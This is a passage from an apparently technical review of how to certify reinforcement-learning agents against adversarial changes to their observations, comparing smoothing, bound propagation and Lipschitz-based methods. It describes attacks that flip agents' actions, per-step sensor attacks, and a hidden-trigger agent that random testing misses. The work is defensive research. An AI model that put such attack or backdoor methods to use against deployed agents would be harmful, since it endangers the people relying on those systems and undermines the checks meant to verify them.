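Such budgets have to be small, as a simple example shows. The overlap argument requires the agent to act partly at random. Suppose it makes its intended move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of three moves at random. It then makes a particular wrong move 3.3% of the time. If the adversary replaces the intended move with that one before the agent randomises, the probability rises 28-fold, to 93%. If the agent normally loses 2% of its rounds, all of those losses might come from making that wrong move at a critical moment. A single override could therefore raise its loss rate to 56%, and two could raise it to about 95%.

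### Guarantees for cautious users and for teams

Some users care more about avoiding bad episodes than about the average. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* adapts ReCePS for them by replacing the average return with the exponential utility

(1/β) · ln **E**[exp(β · return)]

where β is negative and larger negative values mean more caution. With β = −1, an agent that always scores 2 has a utility of 2. An agent that scores 3 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a higher average, 2.4, but a utility of only 1.43.

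The experiments compared agents trained with different values of β. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, guarantees improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then got worse at −0.8. Cautious training usually helped even when the guarantee was for the plain average. A simpler task illustrates a possible reason. The agent watches a machine wear out and can repair it at any time for a cost of 2, or wait until it fails and pay 5. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a false reading is less likely to make it wait too long, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

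The episode theorem may already be enough to provide these guarantees. It bounds the chance of reaching each possible score, and together those bounds give a lower bound on the average of any quantity that rises with the score, including this utility.

An l2 guarantee also covers every adversary with an l1 budget of the same size, because the l1 norm of a change (the sum of the absolute changes) is never smaller than its l2 norm. The paper's separate l1 guarantees therefore add less than they seem to. They are also weaker, because the l1 bound uses only the overlap between the two noise distributions. In the earlier example of a single decision, this gave 61% instead of 91%.

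Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023) also apply smoothing to teams of agents in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They certify each team member's action and then search for a lower bound on the team's reward. They point out that statistical uncertainty accumulates as the team grows, as it does when a tester repeats a test under many conditions. Certifying every action can also be stricter than necessary, because a change in one member's action may make no difference to the team.

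The table compares these guarantees with the original one for whole episodes.

| Method | What it bounds | Adversary's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Average return | l2, whole episode |
| Wu and colleagues, action radius | Change needed to alter one action | l2, one step |
| Wu and colleagues, whole-episode noise | Average or percentile of return | l2, every step |
| Wu and colleagues, search | Lowest return on any path | l2, every step |
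| Mu and colleagues | Average return | l1 or l2 on observations, l0 on actions |
| Risk-sensitive bounds | Exponential utility of return | l1 or l2, whole episode |

### Training for a larger guarantee

Wang and colleagues based CAMP on a formula like CROP's action radius, which grows with the gap between the two highest action values. When they added a reward for wide gaps to ordinary training, the network began to overestimate its values. They therefore trained a reference network to learn the values in the usual way and a second network to choose the same actions while keeping a wide gap.

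Besides the gains on Cartpole described earlier, this clearly raised the guaranteed return in a highway-driving simulator at every noise level tested. In Atari games, where Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.05 and 0.1, the smaller gains were most noticeable over limited ranges:

| Game | Total budgets with the clearest gains |
|---|---|
| Pong, one round | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Bank Heist | 0 to 0.30 |

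Each of these budgets covers a whole episode, and even 0.25 is too small for an adversary to brighten every pixel of a single Pong frame by one grey level.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed returns fall quickly towards zero as the attacker's budget grows, and that even the best guarantees are well below what the same agents score without noise. Better training can raise the win rate under noise, but episode length, observation size and the number of tests also limit the guarantees.

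### Long episodes

If the adversary has a fixed total budget, a longer episode does not in itself weaken the theorem, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of steps. But many real disturbances affect every step. A faulty or hacked sensor might add an error of length ε to each reading, which uses a budget of ε√T over T steps.

The attacks on Hopper described earlier could change each of its 11 readings by up to 0.075 at every step. Together, these changes have a Euclidean length of up to about 0.25 per step, or 7.9 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Even an agent that never failed in 10,000 noisy episodes would need noise with σ of about 2.3 for a guarantee against these attacks, which is about 30 times the largest change they make to any reading. A robot with that much noise in its joint sensors would probably fall over even without an attack.

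Kumar and colleagues' certificate was too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, which has at least 21 rounds. A disturbance that affects every frame therefore uses at least 4.6 times as much budget over a full game as it does in one round.

### Large observations

An adversary who changes every Pong pixel by 1/255 for 100 frames uses a budget of 3.3. If the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, this budget equals 33σ and the guaranteed win rate is effectively zero.

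A tester who sees the agent win 9,800 of 10,000 noisy rounds would need σ to be about 1.8 to guarantee that it wins at least half its rounds against this attack. The typical noise in each pixel would then be nearly twice the difference between black and white. Even if the agent won all 10,000 rounds, σ would have to be about 1. An agent is unlikely to find the ball in a picture that noisy, let alone win every round.

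If an adversary changes every pixel in every frame by the same amount, the guaranteed win rate of the agent with σ = 0.1 and 9,800 wins drops below half once that amount exceeds about one-eighteenth of a grey level.

The difficulty again comes from the gap of about √d between random and chosen perturbations. A tester who knows only the results under noise can't rule out a policy that gives all d pixels equal weight, so σ has to grow in proportion to √d.

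Using other kinds of noise does not avoid the problem. If a certificate uses only how often a model gives each answer under noise, the largest per-pixel change it can cover shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Three papers from 2020 establish versions of this result for image classifiers: *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* by Yang, Duan and colleagues, *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* by Blum, Dick and colleagues, and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* by Kumar, Levine and colleagues. A method that also uses information about the network itself can avoid this limit.

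Episode length and input size both increase the attack budget in Ahmed's path-finding study, where four robots each receive 75 numbers at every step for up to 64 steps. The attack that cut the ordinary team's success rate to 2.5% could change each number by 0.2. Over a full episode, its budget is as much as 27.7, or 277 times the σ of 0.1 that Ahmed used for certification.

### The number of tests

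The number of tests limits the size of the guarantee, even for an agent that never fails under noise. The table shows how many noisy episodes an agent must win without a loss before a tester can guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it wins at least half its episodes under attack. The last column assumes half a second per episode on one graphics processor, which is about the upper limit for a round of Pong.

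| Budget | Episodes without a loss | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 131 | 1 minute |
| 3σ | 2,200 | 18 minutes |
| 4σ | 95,000 | 13 hours |
| 5σ | 10 million | 60 days |
| 6σ | 3 billion | 48 years |

More processors would shorten the testing time, but most agents will be limited first by how often they lose. If an agent's true loss rate under noise is 2%, no amount of testing can raise this budget above 2.05σ. At a loss rate of 10%, the limit is 1.28σ.

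The same ceiling affects certificates for single actions. Ahmed used 500 noisy copies of each observation and a confidence level of 99.9%. With σ = 0.1, the largest radius this test can certify is 0.22, even if the policy chooses the same action every time. The highest average radius in the study was 0.207, so it was probably limited by the number of copies.

The risk-sensitive experiments on Lunar Lander used noise with σ = 0.05 and attack budgets up to 1, which is 20σ. At that distance, the noise distributions with and without an attack hardly overlap, so a valid certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return. The reported advantage of cautious training at larger budgets is therefore meaningful only for budgets of a few σ, up to about 0.2.

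### The price in ordinary play

An agent with a certificate has to act on noisy observations even when nobody is attacking it. Ahmed measured the effect of this noise on the path-finding robots. Without noise, the two policies trained against attacks succeeded about 95% to 97% of the time. When the robots chose each action by a vote over noisy copies of their observations, with σ = 0.1, the success rate fell to about 65% for all the policies in the study. Ahmed considered this impractical and chose to deploy the robots without the noise.

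Training directly for a large certified radius made the results worse. Ahmed taught a second network to copy the actions of a policy already trained against attacks, while increasing the radius.

| Policy | Average certified radius | Success without attack | Success under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Copy trained for a larger radius | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |

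The success rates are for policies acting without noise. Ahmed's explanation is that the copy reached situations the original policy had never encountered, so it had no example to follow there. When Ahmed instead trained for the radius while the robots acted for themselves, the success rate stayed at 95%.

A certified radius for an action shows only that the action is stable, and a bad action can be as stable as a good one. A robot that always waits would get the largest possible radius in every situation but never reach its goal.

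The fall to 65% under smoothing is avoidable, at least in this task. The true value of every number the robots observe is either 0 or 1, marking for example whether a cell contains an obstacle. With σ = 0.1, rounding each noisy number to the nearer of the two would fail to recover the true value only about 3 times in 10 million. Rounding after adding the noise does not affect the certificate, because the proof holds for any fixed way of processing the noisy observation. Even without noise, rounding would undo every attack that changes each number by less than 0.5, including those Ahmed describes in detail. Ahmed deliberately left such preprocessing out of the study. Rounding would not work this way on camera images, because a pixel can take many values.

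For richer observations, an agent has to learn to act well despite the noise. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) observe that smoothed agents often score poorly even without an attack. They propose two training methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, and report higher scores both with and without attacks.

Another tempting idea is to discard the noisy copies that the agent finds confusing and let only the rest vote. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the remaining ones favour the same answer. Putting 90% into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the copies that the system keeps and that favour this answer are only 9% of the total, and an attack can change which copies the system keeps. If the other 1% favour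 a single alternative, the correct calculation is

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)] ≈ 0.49σ

Khilji and colleagues tested a published image classifier that keeps only the noisy copies it classifies with more than 90% confidence. They searched for attacks on 128 images and confirmed that, for 12 of them, an attack within the radius given by the faulty calculation changed the classifier's answer.

The usual formula still holds for a filter if the set of inputs it keeps is convex, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members. A rule that keeps only sensor readings within a fixed range meets this condition. For images, however, such a rule would discard almost everything. Noise pushes a black pixel below zero about half the time, so a noisy copy of a frame with thousands of black pixels would almost never pass. Clipping the values to the allowed range avoids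 this problem because it discards nothing.

Correctly certified filters did not reduce the accuracy lost to smoothing in these experiments. The figures below are the shares of test images that each method classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, using σ = 0.25.

| Test images | Confidence filter, correct certificate | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 17.5% | 24.0% |

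Khilji and colleagues also certified simulated robots that had to avoid hazards while moving to a goal. The guaranteed chance of avoiding hazards stayed above 50% for total budgets of up to 0.02. The adversary shifts the centre of the random proposals from which the controller chooses, so the result does not cover false observations. It also doesn't guarantee that the robots reach their goals. For the image classifier, Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds on separate development images, and not filtering worked best.

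## What can analysing the network prove that sampling cannot?

A smoothing certificate uses only the results of noisy episodes, so it has to allow for the worst network that could have produced them. A tester who has the network's weights can analyse that particular network with bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output for every input within the adversary's budget. The agent can then play without added noise.

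### A box of inputs through a tiny network

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and estimates the value of two moves as

value of up = ReLU(x + y)

value of down = ReLU(x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = y = 0.5, up is worth 1 and down is worth 0, so the agent moves up. The adversary may shift each input by up to ε.

With ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. So x + y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x − y lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which ReLU changes to between 0 and 0.2. Up is worth at least 0.8 and down at most 0.2, so no allowed change can alter the move. This method, called interval bound propagation, covers all the infinitely many points in the box.

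With ε = 0.3, up is worth between 0.4 and 1.6, and down between 0 and 0.6. The ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. But up falls to 0.4 only when x is 0.2, and down reaches 0.6 only when x is 0.8, so these two extremes can't happen together.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this waste by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. The difficulty is a ReLU whose input z might be positive or negative. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l = −0.6 and u = 0.6, so down is worth at most (x − y)/2 + 0.3, and

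up − down ≥ 0.5x + 1.5y − 0.3

The right-hand side is smallest at x = y = 0.2, where it equals 0.1. Up is therefore the better move throughout the box.

| ε | Smallest gap, interval bounds | Smallest gap, linear bounds | True smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.4, both methods fail to prove a true statement. An exact method could treat x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases, since the ReLU is a straight line in each. But every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and calculating exact bounds for a general ReLU network is NP-complete. Practical tools therefore often use sound methods, which never prove a false statement but sometimes give no answer.

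### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

An agent has to act even when a check is inconclusive. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a decision rule called CARRL for this situation. The agent assumes that the true state lies within ε of what it observes. For each action, it calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the network's value estimate across that box, and it takes the action with the highest one. Upper bounds then limit what the agent can lose by not knowing the true state:

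loss ≤ highest upper bound of any action − lower bound of the chosen action

In the tiny network with ε = 0.1, this allows a loss of up to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, although moving up is certainly best and the real loss is zero.

CARRL's bounds apply to the network's own estimates of the return, not to the points the agent actually scores. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct values, and acknowledge that real training will not do so exactly. Even correct values would describe the return only in a future where nobody attacks the agent again.

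The rule still helped in experiments. On Cartpole, with a network of eight hidden units, an attack of 0.075 on each reading cut the undefended agent's average score from 200 to 105. Random noise of up to 0.5, nearly seven times the size of the attack, lowered it only to 145. With a box of 0.1, CARRL brought the score under attack back to 200. But Everett and colleagues used an attack aimed at the undefended decision rule, and an adversary who knew about CARRL might do more damage.

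In a second task, a simulated robot controlled by a network with 128 hidden units had to avoid a pedestrian whose position it observed incorrectly. Larger boxes reduced collisions, but the reward dropped once the box extended more than about 0.2 metres each way. At 2 metres, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. In a large box, more ReLUs could be either active or inactive, which loosens the bounds, and extreme caution can take the robot into situations it never met in training.

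For sensors with Gaussian noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a box extending two standard deviations each way, to account for the worst outcome with 95% confidence. The 95% is right for one reading, but four independent readings all stay inside the box only 83% of the time, and over 200 steps at least one reading will almost certainly fall outside it.

Their Pong experiment didn't need bound propagation because the adversary could only move the ball down by a whole number of pixels, up to seven. The agent ran the network on every possible true position instead. A tester can replace sampling with a complete check whenever the adversary has so few options.

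### From unchanged actions to a whole episode

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) reports the share of steps at which no allowed perturbation could change the agent's action. Each pixel could change by at most one grey level, and the agents were trained with a penalty based on linear bounds.

| Game | Provably unchanged actions |
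|---|---|
| Pong | 100% |
| Freeway | 100% |
| BankHeist | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% |

For agents with ordinary training, the share was zero in every game. It was also zero for a version trained with PGD attacks instead of bounds, although that agent still won at Pong 21–0 under attack. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that an agent is vulnerable. The bounds are often too loose to be useful unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

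A share of 100% gives a guarantee for the whole episode. If the adversary cannot change the first action, the game reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The adversary then cannot change the second action either, and so on to the end. This holds even if the game is random, provided the adversary cannot influence the random events, and it requires checks only along the path the agent actually took.

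Zhang and colleagues tested 50 episodes per game. If those episodes were independent, the Pong result implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 94% of further episodes would also be immune to every attack within the budget. Random testing can support this claim about perturbations chosen by an attacker because each test includes a proof that covers all of them within the budget.

The argument fails at the first unproved step, because a different action there can lead to a state that the agent never visited during the test, where the earlier checks don't apply. The paper's general bound on the loss of return doesn't help, because it depends on the largest change in action probabilities at any state. For an agent that always picks its top action, that change is either 0 or 1. If even one state is unproved, the change must be assumed to be 1, and the bound then exceeds any loss that could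 occur.

A tester could instead follow every action the adversary might cause, as CROP's search does. At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 unproved steps. If two actions are possible at each unproved step, that gives 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, paths. At RoadRunner's rate, just 100 decisions would give more than 10¹⁵ paths.

### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

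RADIAL, one of the defences in the attack experiments described earlier, also uses bounds during training. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, penalise a value network when the range for a worse action comes too close to the range for the chosen one:

penalty = gap × max(0, upper bound of worse action − lower bound of chosen action + gap/2)

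Here the gap is the difference between the two values without an attack. In the tiny network the gap is 1, so the penalty is 1 × (0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.7 at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.1. Multiplying by the gap keeps the penalty small for confusing two moves that are almost equally good.

Oikarinen and colleagues also propose two ways to turn the bounds into a score. One, the absolute worst-case reward, is the lowest return from any sequence of actions that the bounds do not rule out. If both the agent and the game are deterministic, this score is a guaranteed lower bound on the return under attack, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

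The greedy worst-case reward is the total reward along a single path, where the action at each step is the one with the lowest value estimate among those the bounds cannot rule out. It is fast to compute but is not a guaranteed bound on the true worst case. It can be too high, because an action that looks less harmful now may lead to a worse position later. It can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no real attack could cause.

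Oikarinen and colleagues could calculate both scores on a short section of Freeway, and the two scores matched in every episode at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, the greedy score was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. The table gives average results for full games with a budget of one grey level. SA-DQN is the bound-trained method from Zhang and colleagues, which Oikarinen and colleagues retested.

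| Game | Agent | Provably unchanged actions | PGD attack | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| | RADIAL | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | RADIAL | 99.8% | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 97.6% | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| | RADIAL | 98.1% | 1,350 | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 44,300 | 0 |
| | RADIAL | 99.4% | 44,445 | 45,770 |

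SA-DQN's true worst case in RoadRunner could be close to 44,300 or close to zero, because PGD is a weak attack and the greedy score may include impossible actions. The Freeway results show that a higher share of unchanged actions doesn't mean a higher score, and even a perfect share doesn't protect an agent beyond the tested budget. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the budget in Pong to five grey levels, the SA-DQN agent lost by almost 20 points on average, while the RADIAL agent still won 21–0.

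They also avoid calling RADIAL a "certified defense", because training with bounds gives no certificate for observations that nobody has checked.

### Proving safety instead of return

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) certifies only that a simulated car stays out of unsafe states, such as a collision or being too close to another vehicle, because a passenger in a car under attack cares more about avoiding a crash than about arriving on time.

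The agent uses one network to estimate the other vehicles' positions from an image and another to choose an action from those positions. The method bounds each network's output in turn. It starts with a box of possible images and computes a box of possible positions, then a range of values for each action. It uses these ranges to list the actions that the adversary might be able to cause.

A search then follows the agent's normal path from a known start. Wherever the list contains another action, the search simulates that action and continues from the resulting state. If it follows every branch to the time limit without finding an unsafe state, it certifies that budget and tries a larger one. Loose bounds may add impossible actions to the list, which can make the certified budget too small but never too large.

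In highway driving, the search explored at most 5% of the full tree of action sequences with time limits of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and less than 0.001% at 15 steps. The search ignores actions that the adversary cannot cause and stops at the first unsafe state, so it can be small either because the agent is robust or because it fails early. Cars with ordinary training, or with standard training against attacks, received no meaningful certificate. A method that combined RADIAL with a penalty on errors in the estimated positions did consistently well on both reward and certified safety.

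Proving that an agent stays safe is often easier than proving that its path doesn't change, because an adversary may change many of the agent's actions without causing a crash. But the certificate covers at most 15 steps from one known starting state, and by then a crash on the sixteenth step might already be unavoidable. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik's method also requires a simulator that responds predictably to each action and can continue from any state the search reaches.

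### Proofs and samples compared

Only some of these results are guarantees about the return:

| Result | Guarantee about the return |
|---|---|
| CARRL's lower bound on an action | None, because it bounds the network's own estimate |
| Share of provably unchanged actions | The tested return, if the share is 100% |
| Absolute worst-case reward | A true minimum, if the agent and game are deterministic |
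| Greedy worst-case reward | None, because it can be too high or too low |
| Safety search | None, but it rules out unsafe states up to the time limit |

Sampling alone could not have produced the Pong result, which covers an adversary who shifts every pixel by one grey level in every frame of a full game. Smoothing, which does not use the network's weights, would need far too much noise to give a useful guarantee against that adversary.

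Bound propagation would also not certify the earlier agent with a hidden trigger, even though random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger. An allowed input changes the agent's action, so a sound check could not prove that the action never changes.

Bound propagation gives certainty, but only for the observations or starting states that the tester analyses, and it requires access to the network's weights. Smoothing needs neither the weights nor a model of the game, and it works for a network of any size if the tester can run enough episodes. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

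Large networks are a problem for bound propagation mainly because the bounds can get looser with each layer. The calculation can be fast. Everett and colleagues' method took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on Cartpole, compared with 0.24 without bounds, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. The Atari networks that Oikarinen and colleagues analysed have about 3 million weights, based on the layer sizes they report.

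An annual competition compares general verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The seventh competition again compared tools on speed and on how well they scale (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Better tools could rule out more of the actions an adversary might cause at each step, but a proof about a whole episode would still have to follow the remaining branches through the game.

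## When do results from random perturbations carry over to chosen ones?

Results from random tests can bound what an adversary could achieve if the tester also knows something about the attacker or the agent. For example, the tester may know that the attacker has only partial control over the inputs, or that the agent's behaviour changes slowly as its inputs change. Training on random perturbations might also make an agent harder to attack, but the experimental evidence is weak.

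### An attacker with limited choice

Suppose a Pong game picks each serve at random from 1,000 possible serves, and the agent wins 10,000 rounds in a row. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. An opponent then gains some influence over the serve. Let p(x) be the probability of serve x in the test, q(x) its probability under the opponent's influence, and f(x) the probability that the agent loses after serve x. If q(x) ≤ M · p(x) for every serve, then

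failure rate under attack = Σₓ q(x) f(x) ≤ M · Σₓ p(x) f(x) = M · failure rate in the test

An opponent who can restrict the game to any 100 of the serves makes each of them ten times as likely. M is then 10, and the agent loses at most 0.3% of rounds. If the opponent picks one exact serve, M is 1,000 and the bound rises to 30%. If the angle of the serve can take any value in a range, each exact angle has probability zero in the test, so an opponent who picks one makes M infinite and the bound useless. The bound is useless for the same reason when an adversary picks one exact perturbation of a frame.

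No one can tighten the bound without knowing more about the agent, because an opponent who knows which serves defeat it can make each of them M times as likely. This raises the agent's loss rate exactly to the bound, unless the agent starts losing every round first. In games with more than two possible scores, the lowest average return this opponent can force is the average over the worst 1/M of situations. With M = 10, a tester can estimate it by averaging the lowest tenth of the recorded returns. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the lowest returns also reflect bad luck that the opponent doesn't control.

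Some real attackers may fit this condition. Suppose an attacker can't compute a targeted perturbation but can draw k random ones, try them all on a copy of the agent, and use the most damaging. The chosen perturbation is always one of the k draws, so M is at most k. After 10,000 clean rounds, an attacker with 100 draws would have at most a 3% chance of beating the agent.

M is a property of the attacker, so testing the agent cannot establish it. The tester needs a separate reason to trust the limit, such as knowing that a server outside the opponent's control draws the serves. A small limit on each step can still allow a very large M over an episode, because the per-step factors multiply. If an adversary can at most double the probability of any perturbation in each frame, M for a round of 100 frames can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

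### How noise in the agent limits the ratio

When an agent adds noise to its observations, an adversary cannot choose the exact input that the policy receives. The adversary can only shift the centre of the noise, which can keep M finite.

The simplest case is Laplace noise, whose density at a distance z from the centre is proportional to exp(−|z|/λ). If the adversary changes an observation by amounts that add up to B, ignoring sign, no noisy observation becomes more than

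M = exp(B/λ)

times as likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, use this ratio to certify image classifiers. It extends easily to whole episodes. At each step the ratio is at most exp(bₜ/λ), where bₜ is the size of that step's change, whatever the adversary has seen so far. Multiplying over the steps gives exp(B/λ) again, with B now the total over the episode, so the bound also covers adaptive adversaries.

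Suppose the Pong agent plays with Laplace noise of λ = 0.1 and wins 9,800 of 10,000 rounds. The Clopper-Pearson bound puts its loss rate at no more than 2.25%. With an attack budget of B = 0.1, the multiplier M is 2.7, so the agent loses at most 6.1% of its rounds under attack. With B = 0.3, M is 20 and the agent loses at most 45%. Brightening every pixel of a single frame by one grey level uses a budget of about 28. M is then about 10¹²⁰, so the calculated limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

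With Gaussian noise the ratio has no upper limit, so M is infinite, but very large ratios are rare. If the adversary's l2 budget equals σ, the ratio exceeds 10 in only about 0.25% of unattacked episodes. The smoothing theorem uses the whole distribution of ratios, so it still gives a useful guarantee.

### Covering the inputs when behaviour changes slowly

A tester can also limit the attacker's success by knowing how quickly the agent's behaviour can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

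|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

for all inputs x and y in a region. For a smooth function, L is the size of the steepest gradient in the region, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out.

Let g be the gap between the agent's estimated values for its best and second-best actions, and let L be the most g can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose every input the adversary can create lies within a distance r of some tested input. If the agent prefers the same action at every tested input, with a gap of at least m, then the gap is at least m − L·r at all of those inputs. If m − L·r is positive, a finite set of tests proves that no allowed perturbation can change the action, even when there are infinitely many.

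The difficulty is the number of tests required. Covering a d-dimensional ball with balls a tenth of its radius takes at least 10ᵈ of them, because each has only 1/10ᵈ of its volume.

| Input to the agent | Numbers | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 100 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 10,000 |
| Hopper | 11 | 100 billion |
| Cartpole with five frames of memory | 20 | 10²⁰ |
| One Pong frame | 7,056 | 10⁷⁰⁵⁶ |

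For Cartpole this is practical. If the adversary can change each of the four readings by up to ε, the tester can divide each range into ten parts and test the centre of each of the 10,000 resulting boxes. At the 0.24 milliseconds per decision that Everett and colleagues measured, this takes about 2.4 seconds for one observation and eight minutes for an episode of 200 steps. Random draws can replace the grid, but the tester needs about 122,000 of them for a 95% chance of at least one in every box. Even then, the greatest distance from an input to the nearest tested point can be double what it is with the grid.

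For a Pong frame, using larger balls doesn't help enough. Even with balls half the radius, the tester would need at least 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ tests.

Limiting how quickly an agent's actions change also doesn't limit how quickly its return changes. When an agent always picks its highest-ranked action, a tiny change in the input can switch the action, and a single wrong move can lose the round. But if the tester can show that no action changes at any step, the earlier argument for the Pong agent with provably unchanged actions gives a guarantee for the whole episode.

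### Estimating the limit from samples

If L is small enough, one test is sufficient. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that no perturbation shorter than

gap at the true input / L

can change a classifier's answer. The same formula applies to an agent's choice between two actions. In the tiny network from the previous section, the gap between moving up and moving down is 1, and it falls by at most 2ε when the adversary shifts each input by up to ε. Moving up is therefore the better move for every ε below 0.5. Interval and linear bounds both failed to prove this at ε = 0.4.

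The formula needs a valid L, which is hard to find for a large network. An easy method is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change. For the tiny network this gives 4 instead of 2, which halves the guaranteed range. If each of ten layers doubled the overestimate, L would be about 1,000 times too large.

Weng and colleagues therefore estimate L from random samples to calculate their score, called CLEVER. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, measure the size of the gradient at each point, and record the largest value in each batch.

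The steepest of the 512,000 gradients would probably underestimate L, since the samples may miss the steepest point. Weng and colleagues therefore extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the rescaled maximum of a growing number of independent draws converges to a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the 500 recorded maxima. They use the estimated endpoint as L and divide the gap by it.

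The scores look plausible on average. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the average score was 0.466 when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, and the average successful attack had a length of 0.595. But for 23% of the images, the score was larger than the length of an attack that had already succeeded. Weng and colleagues point out that these differences were small, but even a small excess means the score is not a lower bound. For two other networks, these errors occurred on no more than 4% of images.

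### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that the error can be far larger. He takes a vulnerable network and adds a first step that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding hardly changes the images, so an attack that moves pixels by more than one level still works. But very small changes almost never move a pixel to a new level, so they rarely affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every random point, and the CLEVER score indicates that the network is extremely robust.

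CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, L. A staircase with sudden jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. This makes L finite but enormous, and samples are less likely to land on the ramps the narrower they are. For a Pong frame, the ramps would have to take up less than one part in 70 billion of each step for there to be a 95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them. Ramps that narrow would be indistinguishable from jumps at ordinary computer precision.

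In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a tool for people who can see inside the network. These users can ignore the rounding step when they calculate gradients, since a rounded image is almost the same as the original. With this correction, rounding each colour to 3 bits lowered one network's average score from 0.142 to 0.102 (for the easiest wrong label to reach), so rounding no longer made the network look safer.

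This deals with the staircase when the tester knows it is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that such a tester might get reasonable estimates, but numerical errors elsewhere in a network can hide its gradients in the same way, without warning. His broader objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", still applies. Weng and colleagues' second version of the score, which also samples curvature, gave similar results to the first, but this is only weak support because both versions depend on random points and can miss the same steep region.

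The reverse Weibull distribution may also fit the 500 maxima perfectly and still be misleading, because a good fit only shows that the distribution describes the sampled gradients. If a network is steep only near a rare trigger pattern, random points will almost never land there, and the estimated maximum gradient will reflect the rest of the ball.

### Do agents trained on random perturbations resist attacks?

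Developers often train agents on random perturbations to help them cope with unfamiliar conditions. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) pass most of the agent's frames through a small network layer with random weights, which alters colours and textures but leaves the layout intact. They draw new weights at every training iteration. At test time, the agent averages its decisions over ten random layers.

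They then attacked the agents with FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, using a budget of 0.01 per pixel. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin, and its figures are success rates. In the DeepMind Lab task, the agent collects objects in a maze, and the figures are scores.

| Task | Training | No attack | FGSM | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one level | Ordinary | 100% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
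| | Randomized | 100% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | Ordinary | 96.2% | 77.4% | 19.5% |
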